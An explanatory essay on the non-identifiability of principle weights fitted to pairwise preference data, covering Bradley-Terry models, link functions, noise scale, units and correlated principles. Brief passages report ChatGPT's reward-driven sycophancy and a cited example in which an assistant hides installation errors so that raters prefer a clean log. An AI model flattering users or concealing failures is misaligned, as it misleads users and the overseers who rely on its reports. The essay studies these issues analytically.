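# Non-identifiability of principle weights inferred from pairwise preference data

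## Preference data, principles and weights

Pairwise preference data are records of choices between two texts. A person reads a prompt and two responses to it, usually written by language models, and marks the better one. Companies use these choices to train and rank language models. Researchers also try to infer from them which criteria people applied, such as honesty or brevity, and how much weight they gave each one.

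A pairwise comparison records which of two responses a person, called the rater, prefers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Community Alignment, a dataset in which raters held conversations about values with a language model. The prompt asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. The first response recommends timeless pieces, such as a black tuxedo with a crisp white shirt and a bow tie. The second argues that sustainability should come first even at formal events, and suggests renting or thrift shopping. The rater preferred the first response.

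The rater may care little about the environment, or may care a great deal but have asked about clothes, disliked being lectured, or wanted to hear about an actual garment. The label is the same in every case. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that each comparison records a choice and not the rationale behind it. Raters did write explanations for part of Community Alignment, but the usual record, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, contains only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

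To train on these records, developers usually build a reward model first. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, and training adjusts it until preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot trained this way, using reward models built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, use the comparisons without a separate reward model.

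Evaluation uses the same kind of data. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare responses from two models, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. The labels are not ground truth in either use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that raters work under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

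### Principles, constitutions and scores

A principle is a criterion, stated in words, for judging one response better than another, such as "prefer the more concise answer". A constitution is a list of principles meant to guide or explain preferences. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. In this method, as outlined in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people write the list, a language model critiques and revises responses using principles from it, and the model then makes preference judgements that are used for reinforcement learning. An analyst explaining an existing dataset instead starts with the preferences and tries to infer the principles.

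Doing arithmetic with principles requires principle scores, which measure how well a response satisfies a principle. These scores now usually come from a judge model, a language model that applies principles to responses or picks the better response. The scales vary. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a yes or no for each criterion, or a probability between the two. Clifford and colleagues have the judge model compare the two responses and return A, B or "not applicable".

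In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria that a judge model can score, including overstating certainty and facilitating harmful acts. They scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately, so that a higher score always means more of one thing. Scoring sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, required more than the response itself, because agreement with a user can be sincere. The judge model therefore compares the original response with new responses to a version of the prompt that omits the user's opinion.

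### From weights to choices

The standard model adds the scores up. Write $s_k(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ on principle $k$. The overall value of the response is

$$V(x,y) = w_1 s_1(x,y) + w_2 s_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K s_K(x,y).$$

Each weight $w_k$ multiplies a principle's score before the addition. A higher score raises the value if the weight is positive and lowers the value if the weight is negative.

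For a comparison between responses A and B, only the gaps between their scores matter. The difference vector $d$ lists them, one entry per principle: A's score minus B's. The difference in overall value is then $w \cdot d = w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_K d_K$, and the Bradley-Terry model converts it into a probability of choice:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot d}}.$$

Under this formula, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's value minus B's. The probability of choosing A is 0.5 when the values are equal, about 0.73 when A's is higher by 1, and about 0.88 when it is higher by 2. The formula allows for a rater who sometimes picks the response with the lower value, but less often as the gap widens.

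*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths" in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. In its original form, each competitor has its own fixed strength, and analysts still use this form to rank language models. Reward models replace the fixed strength with a function of the prompt and response, so the formula also covers responses nobody has compared yet. In most reward models, a neural network computes this function and its inner workings are hard to interpret, but the weighted sum is a special case that is easy to read.

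The model also cannot represent cyclic preferences, which Fang and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of values to the three options reproduces their choices.

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, published enough numbers to work one probability out by hand. A user asks what can be created with the Java programming language. The first response explains that Java is a language for creating applications that run on a computer. The second consists of the word "Robots". The model GPT-3.5 scored both, on scales with mean 0 and variance 1 across the training data, and the weights come from a fit to human choices in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset. The three largest weights give:

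| Principle | Weight | First response | Second response | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.172 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.422 |

The last column adds up to about 0.83, so the probability that a rater chooses the fuller answer, based on these three principles alone, is $1/(1+e^{-0.83})$, or about 0.70. The complete model has fourteen features, and the other eleven would change this probability.

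Factuality has the smallest weight of the three but supplies half the total, because the two responses differ most on it. A principle's weight therefore doesn't measure how much it mattered in a particular choice. Readability, another of the fourteen principles, scored 0.559 for both responses, so it adds nothing to the total whatever its weight.

### From choices back to weights

Predicting a choice from scores and weights is arithmetic, but inferring the scores and weights from choices is harder. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that a preference between two responses does not identify which criteria either response met, even though criterion-level judgements determine the preference. Researchers have taken two main approaches to this inference problem.

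In the older method, an analyst picks features, obtains scores for both responses in every comparison, subtracts them to get the difference vectors, and fits a logistic regression to the labels. The regression finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Go and colleagues did this with thirteen features they wrote themselves, plus response length, on 20,000 examples from each of two datasets.

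Go and colleagues also repeated the scoring with a smaller judge model, Flan-T5-XL. The weights for detail and factuality barely changed (0.244 and 0.227), but the largest weight, 0.420, was now on whether the response considers the context, and helpfulness dropped out of the top three. They fairly describe the two orderings as generally consistent apart from a few features. Still, the two fits give different answers about what the raters cared about most, even though they use the same dataset.

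A list written in advance can only yield weights for what is on it, so Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the features. This is a neural network that describes each item with a handful of features from a larger learned set. Theirs learned 32 ways in which paired responses differ, with about four active in a typical pair, and a language model described each one in words. They then regressed the labels on each feature separately, controlling for the difference in length. Go and colleagues fitted all their features together, so the two sets of coefficients mean different things. When a feature is fitted separately, its coefficient can also reflect other features that tend to accompany it. Used jointly to predict choices, the learned features achieved about two thirds of the improvement over chance that a fine-tuned reward model did, so they miss a good part of what is predictable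 in the labels.

The second route skips the choice of features and asks a language model for explanations. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which a language model reads labelled comparisons and writes principles that would account for the labels, such as "select the more polite output". The method keeps the principles that best help a judge model reproduce the original labels. The result is a short constitution in ordinary English that is easy to read and edit. It has no numerical weights, so when politeness favours one response and brevity the other, the judge model has to resolve the conflict itself. Findeis and colleagues call the constitution a "non-unique" compression of the data.

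Some papers combine these routes. For image generation, *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) has a model write the criteria, then uses logistic regression on preference data to discard most of them and weight the rest. Gaebler and colleagues took their criteria from an existing constitution and fitted weights for 89 of them. Language models rather than people supplied the rankings, and the same model that ranked the responses also scored them. The weights therefore describe the model's preferences, which may not resemble any person's.

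### What people want the weights for

The most modest use is auditing, in which a company checks which traits its comparisons favor before training on them. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely human choices follow particular traits, on a scale from −1 to 1 that combines agreement beyond chance with how often the trait separates the two responses. On Chatbot Arena data, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and concision −0.09. These scores are correlations computed separately for each trait, not weights, and the paper warns that raters may not have intended to encourage a trait even where the data select for it.

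Some audits find unwanted preferences. In the Arena data, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, often when the refusal was right and the alternative was toxic. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Finding the offending comparisons was enough for this repair, and the raters' reasons for their choices mattered little.

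OpenAI has had to work out after release how reward signals had shaped its models' behaviour. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the "relative weighting" of reward signals shapes a model's behaviour. A new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had probably helped to weaken the one that kept sycophancy in check. A year later, OpenAI traced a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), in 76.2% of the datasets audited, that reward gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same task without them. By then the words had spread to conversations unrelated to that personality.

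To predict preferences in new cases, the weights must do more than fit the existing comparisons. Across the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowers a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. If raters dislike the subject itself, a response about it should also lose when the user asks how to cut a household's carbon emissions, but if they only dislike irrelevance, it should win there. Both explanations fit the tuxedo example, but a reward model that wrongly learned a dislike of the subject would penalise good answers to environmental questions.

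Claims about what people value go further still. Movva and colleagues doubt that the 34 points reflect indifference to the environment, because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts they examined and three quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or on the left. That seems the better reading, but it relies on a survey answer and an examination of the prompts, and the regression coefficient would have been the same without either.

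People routinely use background knowledge to make such inferences. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would probably assume that small classes influenced the choice and that Brown's earlier place in the alphabet did not. A standard Bradley-Terry model lacks this knowledge and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible explanation.

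A preference dataset contains raters' choices, from which an analyst wants to infer the principles behind those choices and the weight of each principle. Many combinations of principles and weights can produce the same choices, so the weights may not be identifiable, meaning that even unlimited comparisons of the same kind would not determine them.

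## What a set of comparisons fixes and what it leaves open

Let $f(w)$ be everything an analyst would observe from a rater with weights $w$, given unlimited comparisons of one kind. If the rater's choice on the same pair can vary, $f(w)$ is a list of choice probabilities, one per pair. The weights are identifiable if no other weights would produce the same data, that is, if $f(w) = f(w')$ only when $w = w'$. They are partially identifiable if the data rule out some weightings but leave more than one possible. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) define the problem this way for reward functions in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They group together reward functions that would produce identical data. With enough data, a learning method can find the right group, but it cannot use the data to tell which member is correct.

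A fact about the weights can be identifiable even when the weights are not. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026), a paper in choice theory, distinguishes identifying a parameter, which requires that only one value fit the data, from identifying a function of the parameter, which requires only that the function give the same result for every value that fits. An analyst may therefore learn that a rater gives helpfulness more weight than brevity without learning how much more.

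Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues, 2026) describes identification as a game. The first player asks questions about preferences and then names a model. The second player answers without committing to any preferences in advance, and wins if a different model also fits every answer. If the only problem is scarce data, further questions narrow the range of models that fit, but if the questions are of the wrong kind, the second player can win however many are asked.

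*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) gives an example of the wrong kind of question. In its model, the values of different responses vary from one choice to the next and can rise and fall together. No number of pairwise choices reveals both the average values and the correlations, but choices of the best of three responses do. More labels help only when the problem is too few labels, and in practice this is easy to confuse with asking the wrong kind of question, because a regression that penalises large weights returns a single set of weights in either case.

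### The weightings that fit

Researchers in decision analysis encountered this problem before chatbots were trained on preference data. They usually fitted a single value function to a person's comparisons of a few options. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, objected that many functions usually fit and that picking one is arbitrary. They proposed keeping every function that fits, an approach now known as robust ordinal regression. For a weighted sum, this means keeping all the admissible weights, which are those that agree with the recorded choices and the analyst's assumptions.

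A small example shows how much the comparisons can leave open. Suppose three principles, helpful, concise and cautious, have weights that sum to 1, and the rater always chooses the response with the higher overall value. Response A wins three comparisons. The table gives each comparison's difference vector, $d$, with the principles in that order, and A's margin, $w \cdot d$, under two candidate weightings. The last row is a comparison the rater has not seen.

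| Difference vector | What a win for A requires | Margin under (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) | Margin under (0.45, 0.15, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | helpful outweighs concise | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| (1, 0, −1) | helpful outweighs cautious | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | concise and cautious together outweigh helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1, −1), new | concise outweighs cautious | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Both weightings reproduce all three choices. In the new comparison, responses A and B are equally helpful, and A is more concise but less cautious. The first weighting predicts that A wins, and the second predicts that B wins by the same margin.

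Many other weightings fit the comparisons as well as these two do. The first two wins make helpful the largest weight, so it must exceed one third. The third keeps it below one half. On a diagram of all weightings that sum to 1, the ones that fit all three comparisons form a triangle with corners at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). The edges are excluded because one of the comparisons would be a tie there. Inside the triangle, the weight on concise can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and so can the weight on cautious. Any number of further comparisons with the same three difference vectors would leave the triangle unchanged, but one comparison with the difference vector (0, 1, −1) would cut it in half.

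Greco and colleagues call A necessarily preferred to B if every admissible value function gives A at least as high a value as B, and possibly preferred if at least one does. Checking this takes two linear programs, one for the lowest margin the admissible weights allow and one for the highest. If the admissible weights form a triangle, checking its corners is enough. For the difference (2, −1, 0), where A is much more helpful and somewhat wordier, the margin runs from 1/3 to 1, so A is necessarily preferred. For (0, 1, −1), it runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the data don't determine which is preferred.

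Some necessary verdicts follow only from combining comparisons. Adding the first and third difference vectors gives (0, 0, 1), and since A won both comparisons, the sum must also have a positive margin. The rater therefore values caution, although no comparison tested caution alone and nobody assumed that its weight was positive. In general, a win for A is necessary exactly when the new difference vector is a sum of observed ones, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. The undecided vector (0, 1, −1) is the second observed vector minus the first. Concision therefore outweighs caution only if the second win had a larger margin than the first, and the choices do not record margins.

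With no comparisons, necessary preference holds only in cases of dominance, where one option is at least as good as the other on every criterion. Each informative comparison adds more necessary preferences. Sometimes no weighting fits the comparisons. Greco and colleagues list the possible reasons: the person does not add criteria up, made a mistake, has unstable preferences, or used a criterion missing from the list. The lack of a fit is not enough to tell which of these happened.

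In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the method on real raters from the MultiPref dataset, who judged pairs of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. For each of 80 raters, Pan and colleagues took up to four early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted, computed the admissible weights, and applied them to the rater's later judgements. At least one weighting fit the early comparisons for 78 of the raters. The resulting sets of weights decided 110 of 4,847 later comparisons that dominance had left open, a gain of about 2.3 percentage points. Raters had expressed a definite preference in 106 of the 110, and in 16 of those the preference contradicted the verdict, an error rate of 15%, compared with 0.7% under dominance.

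A handful of comparisons narrowed the weights only slightly, and the added verdicts were far less reliable than the word "necessary" suggests. A verdict is "necessary" if it follows on the assumption that the rater applies one fixed weighted sum. Some of these raters probably did not apply one, or applied it inconsistently, and the 16 errors do not show which.

### What repeated choices add

Suppose the rater judges the same pairs many times and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. How often A wins then gives information about the size of the margin. As Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, the logistic function never takes the same value twice, so each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value.

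The model can account for differences in rater consistency by multiplying the margin by a noise scale $\beta$, which is higher for more consistent raters. The log-odds of choosing A are then $\beta\,(w \cdot d)$. With $\beta = 10$ and weights (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), A wins the three pairs 62%, 95% and 73% of the time. With weights (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), A wins them 95%, 62% and 73% of the time. The two weightings therefore produce different win rates, although they gave identical data when each choice was certain.

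The weights can be worked out by hand from the three frequencies, which correspond to log-odds of 0.5, 3 and 1. The first and third add up to 1.5, which is $\beta$ times the weight on cautious. The second and third add up to 4, which is $\beta$ times the weight on concise. All three add up to 4.5, which is $\beta$ times the weight on helpful. The three products sum to 10, and dividing each by 10 returns the original weights.

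Oddly, the rater's inconsistency is what makes the weights recoverable. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an agent that acts over many steps, where raters compare trajectories (sequences of states and actions) by their total reward. If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with a known noise scale, unlimited comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour fix the reward for every step that can occur. If raters never err, the same comparisons are always consistent with the reward multiplied by any positive number. In some environments they are consistent with any change that preserves the order of rewards and keeps zero at zero. Without noise, comparisons show which of two rewards is higher but not how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons "rely very heavily on the precise structure of the decision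 noise".

The next table tests that warning on the three-principle example by keeping the same three frequencies and changing the link function, which is the rule that converts a difference in value into a probability. Nobody observes this function directly. The random-choice row assumes that the rater picks at random 8% of the time. The straight-line row assumes that probability rises in proportion to the difference in value.

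| Link function | Helpful | Concise | Cautious | Concise ÷ cautious | Winner on (0, 1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.7 | A |
| Normal distribution | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 2.5 | A |
| Logistic with 8% random choices | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 3.6 | A |
| Straight line | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 1.9 | B |

Every row reproduces the observed frequencies perfectly. The order of the weights is the same in every row, and it would be the same under any link that rises with the margin and is the same for all pairs. The ratio of the concise weight to the cautious weight ranges from 1.9 to 3.6, so the rows disagree about which response is preferred when A is one point more concise and two points less cautious. The logistic estimate that brevity matters 2.7 times as much as caution therefore depends on the choice of curve as well as on the rater's preferences.

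More varied comparisons can test the link. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, treats the link as unknown and proves that sufficiently rich comparisons still fix the rewards, up to their scale and a constant for each prompt. For any three responses to one prompt, the difference in reward between the first and third must equal the difference between the first and second plus the difference between the second and third. A wrong link stretches large differences more or less than small ones, so the inferred differences no longer add up.

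In the example, a fourth pair with difference vector (0, 0, 1) provides such a check, because its vector is the sum of two observed vectors. The logistic link predicts that A wins 81.8% of the time, the straight line 85.4%, and the normal distribution 82.3%. A few hundred repeats would probably be enough to distinguish the straight line from the other two. Distinguishing the logistic from the normal would take about 18,000 repeats, even if the other three frequencies were known exactly. More data could therefore settle the choice among these links in principle, but no rater will judge one pair 18,000 times. In practice, the "repeats" in preference datasets come from pooling different pairs with similar difference vectors.

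Pooling assumes the noise scale is the same for every pair, but Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that it often isn't. Choices can come out near 50–50 because the two responses are about equally good, or because they differ in a way that takes effort to notice. Xing therefore gives each pair its own multiplier for attention, and a separate term for default tendencies such as favouring whichever response comes first.

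Repeated choices add no information about the weights if attention can vary freely. The weighting (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) produced its frequencies at a constant $\beta$ of 10. The other weighting, (0.45, 0.15, 0.40), reproduces them exactly if $\beta$ is 1.67 for the first pair, 60 for the second and 10 for the third. Every other point in the triangle also reproduces them with a suitable set of multipliers, so the frequencies narrow the weights no further than three single choices did. If free default terms are added, even the direction of a majority may reflect the default. Xing proves that no method can separate reward, attention and defaults from choice frequencies alone.

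Varying attention can also make a Bradley-Terry fit rank options differently from the majorities in its data. Suppose the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C, whose difference is easy to see. Most choices favor A over B and A over C. But with equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, so B ranks first because of its large margin over C. Xing builds a similar example in which A really is the best of the three.

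A partial test is whether the log-odds around any cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, add up to zero, as they must if one score per item explains the choices. Votes on Chatbot Arena fail this test by more than sampling error would explain. Uneven attention would explain the failure, but so might differences among the voters or their prompts. Passing the test would not be conclusive either, since some defaults pass it. For example, if raters consistently default to familiar formats, the fitted scores absorb that habit as if it were a value.

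### Constants, noise and units

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, three quantities remain free, and they do different amounts of damage.

The least harmful ambiguity is a constant for each prompt. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that adding 5 to the value of every response to one prompt changes no difference and therefore no choice. The weights do not change either, since they apply only to differences in scores. But the comparisons give no basis for judging whether either response was any good, or for comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that learned values are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If raters compared poems only with poems, the data could not be used to compare a poem with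 a piece of code.

The noise scale causes more trouble because comparisons fix only the product of $\beta$ and the weights. Weights of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) with $\beta = 10$ and weights of (4.5, 4, 1.5) with $\beta = 1$ give the same probability for every possible pair. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 selects the first version, but this is a convention and not a finding about the rater. Ratios between weights within one fit are unaffected, but raw coefficients from two fits are not comparable. If one group's coefficients are all twice as large as another's, its members may care more about everything, or they may choose more consistently. Differences in consistency can be large. In a dataset of perceptual judgements that Xing examined, people differed sixfold in how sharply their choices responded to the same gap.

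Comparisons still leave the scale of the values open when the noise varies from response to response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) fits a mean and spread for the value of each response, and proves that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. Fixing the means and spreads requires additional information, and the paper uses the probability that each response clears two set standards of quality. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers comparisons with known margins. These margins fix the scale only if they cannot all be expressed as differences between values assigned to the responses.

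The third freedom is the unit of each principle score, and it undermines the statements people most want to make. Doubling every score on a principle and halving its weight leaves the rater's choices unchanged. In the example, if a new judge model scores caution on a scale ten times finer, a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 10, and the weight on caution falls from 0.15 to 0.015. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.52, 0.46 and 0.02. Caution's share of the total weight has dropped from 15% to 2%, although the rater would still make the same choices.

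The claim "helpfulness matters twice as much as brevity" has no meaning until someone states the range of each criterion. Greco and colleagues do this by scoring the worst level of each criterion as 0 and the best as 1, so a weight is the value of going from worst to best. The claim then means that moving from the least to the most helpful response adds twice as much value as moving from the least to the most concise.

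The convention makes the claim clear, but the weights still depend on the range of responses in the data. Suppose each extra word lowers the rater's opinion of a response by the same small amount, and the responses run from 50 to 1,050 words. If the analyst drops everything over 550 words, the weight on conciseness halves relative to the others, although the rater's attitude to length has not changed. Standardised scores, such as those of Go and colleagues, have the same problem because their unit is one standard deviation in the training data. A dataset with twice the spread in length would give the same rater twice the weight on length.

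The safest statements describe trade-offs between measured quantities, such as "This rater would accept 100 extra words in return for one more point of helpfulness." Such a statement stays true when the weights are rescaled, though it still depends on how the judge model scores helpfulness.

### When any of the answers will do

Skalse and colleagues observe that identifying the reward uniquely is often unnecessary, because every reward function that fits the data may lead to the same outcome. They represent the intended use of the reward as a function $g$. For example, $g(R)$ could be the behaviour that is best under reward $R$. The ambiguity in the data does not affect that use if any two rewards that produce the same data also have the same $g$.

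Some of what comparisons leave open is harmless. Adding a constant to every response's score for a given prompt never changes which response is best, and neither does multiplying all the weights by ten. Lang and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry comparisons completely determine the best behaviour, provided that raters see everything relevant. Changing the units of the scores is also harmless if the weights change to match. The noise scale can matter, because RLHF also limits how far a chatbot may drift from the original model. Kallus notes that the scale of the reward makes no difference if developers set the permitted amount of drift. It does matter if they instead set a fixed penalty per unit of drift, because larger rewards then justify more drift.

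How much the comparisons fix depends on the noise in them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a rater who compares the outcomes and never errs will rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last. Both reward functions therefore fit the choices perfectly, yet they recommend opposite actions.

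Even the added constant can do harm when tasks vary in length. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. Adding 2 points per step leaves every comparison between equally long stretches of behaviour unchanged. But the agent now gains a point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. This matters little for a chatbot that writes one reply and stops, but it could matter for systems that decide when a job is finished.

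Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of what occurred. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater may prefer the resulting clean log to an honest one that shows a failure, and standard training then rewards concealment. If the analyst knows exactly what raters believe about the parts they cannot see and corrects for it, the comparisons determine the values up to a constant in some cases. In others, many sets of values remain possible, and acting on the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

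Treating different weights as interchangeable because they produce the same behaviour fails most often in new kinds of cases, since the behaviour is the same only in the situations the data covered. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons place no constraint on the reward for any step that could not occur in the training environment. If such a step becomes possible later, its learned reward reflects only the biases of the learning method, not anything about the rater.

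Results for learning from demonstrations are worse. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, under standard assumptions, the ambiguity is harmless if the environment stays the same. But if the effects of actions change, even in a single state, the rewards that fit the demonstrations include some that are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure permits. This theorem assumes that rewards may depend on where each action leads, and it does not carry over directly to comparisons, which can reveal more than demonstrations do. Still, it shows that keeping the environment nearly the same is not enough by itself to make the ambiguity harmless.

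The three-principle example has the same weakness. The two weightings always agree when a chatbot chooses between responses that differ as the original three pairs did, so a developer could use either. But if the company then offers the chatbot to hospitals, the candidate answers may often be equally helpful, leaving a choice between a brief one and a careful one. The weightings disagree on every such choice. Training can produce the same shift without any new customers, because it rewards responses with high overall value. Once a chatbot has learned to be as helpful as it can, it will increasingly write answers that differ only on the other two principles.

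The reply does not help anyone who wants the weights themselves. Skalse and Abate make this distinction for demonstrations, where imitating a person's behaviour does not require recovering the person's real preferences, but understanding the person does. A report on what raters value is an attempt to understand them, so it needs their real preferences. Two weightings can train identical chatbots and still imply opposite conclusions about whether the raters put brevity above caution.

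## Principles that vary together, never vary, or are missing from the list

In the three-principle example, the comparisons involved trade-offs between the principles, and the rater cared only about what was on the list. Analysts of real preference data cannot count on either condition, because someone else usually generated the responses and no one can list everything the raters cared about.

If a nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $v \cdot d = 0$ for every difference vector $d$ in the data, then the weights $w$ and $w + v$ give the same probability for every recorded choice, and repeating the comparisons cannot distinguish them. To rule this out, a dataset with $K$ principles needs $K$ difference vectors, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

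### Principles that move together

Suppose a judge model scores responses on "thorough" and "detailed", and in every comparison the gap $g$ between A and B is the same on both. The margin is $w_1 g + w_2 g = (w_1 + w_2)\,g$, so the choices determine only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 0.6, the rater may value both equally, care only about thoroughness, or dislike detail (−0.4) and prize thoroughness (1.0). If the gaps on two principles are always equal and opposite, as they nearly are for "detailed" and "brief", the choices determine only the difference between the weights.

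Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates are common and almost as bad. When the gaps on two principles have correlation $r$, the correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-r^2)$. The factor is about 10 at $r = 0.95$ and 50 at $r = 0.99$. The formula comes from linear regression and holds approximately for logistic regression when most choices are fairly close. The next table applies it to 10,000 such comparisons, with gaps measured in standard deviations.

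| Correlation | Inflation factor | Standard error of each weight | Of their sum | Of their difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.126 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.142 | 0.020 | 0.283 |

As two principles become more correlated, an analyst can still estimate the sum of their weights precisely but can't reliably tell which principle matters more, which is what people want to know. For scale, the largest and third-largest weights that Go and colleagues reported differed by 0.059. At a correlation of 0.99, an analyst would need half a million comparisons to estimate each weight as precisely as 10,000 would allow without the correlation.

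With more than two principles, the $r^2$ in the formula becomes $R^2$, the share of one principle's variation that all the others together predict. $R^2$ can be high even when no two principles are strongly correlated. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) shows that a weight's variance grows without limit as $R^2$ approaches 1, even in a large dataset. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports the convention that a variance inflation factor above 5 deserves attention and one above 10 indicates a problem.

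Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how correlation between principles affects a reward model. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response from 0 to 5 on truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated the choices themselves, giving truthfulness a weight of 0.25 and instruction-following 0.75. They then built training sets of 15,000 comparisons, varying how strongly the difference in truthfulness between the two responses correlated with the difference in instruction-following. The reward models received the texts but not the scores.

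As the correlation between the two scores rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on new pairs of the same kind, and from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs where the two scores favoured different responses. An ordinary test on held-out comparisons would therefore miss most of the loss in accuracy. The conflicting pairs were harder even at zero correlation, probably because a conflict between principles leaves a smaller margin, but the further drop of nearly 7 points is due to the training data. The correlation in UltraFeedback as published is 0.63.

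Conflicts matter because a response that is better on both principles wins under any positive weights, so if the rater never errs, only conflicts are informative. For normally distributed gaps, a formula from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar puts conflicts at half of all pairs when the correlation is 0, 28% when it is 0.63, and 14% when it is 0.9. They correctly call this a statistical problem rather than a failure of identification, since unlimited data would still determine the weights at any correlation below 1. But a fixed dataset may contain too few conflicts to estimate the weights precisely.

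Some of the correlation between principles comes from the responses. Better responses tend to improve on several attributes at once, as *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) observes. Longer texts also contain more of most features. *Persuasion Index* counts rhetorical features in arguments, and several of its dimensions are correlated through length.

The scorer can also make principles look more correlated than they are in the text. A teacher who likes an essay may mark up both its grammar and its argument, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this effect in judge models that scored essays on separate traits. After subtracting what a calibration model predicted, the remaining scores on different traits still had an average correlation of 0.26, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across judge models. The size of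 the effect is uncertain, because the same human raters had correlations between 0 and 0.26 under one calibration and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another.

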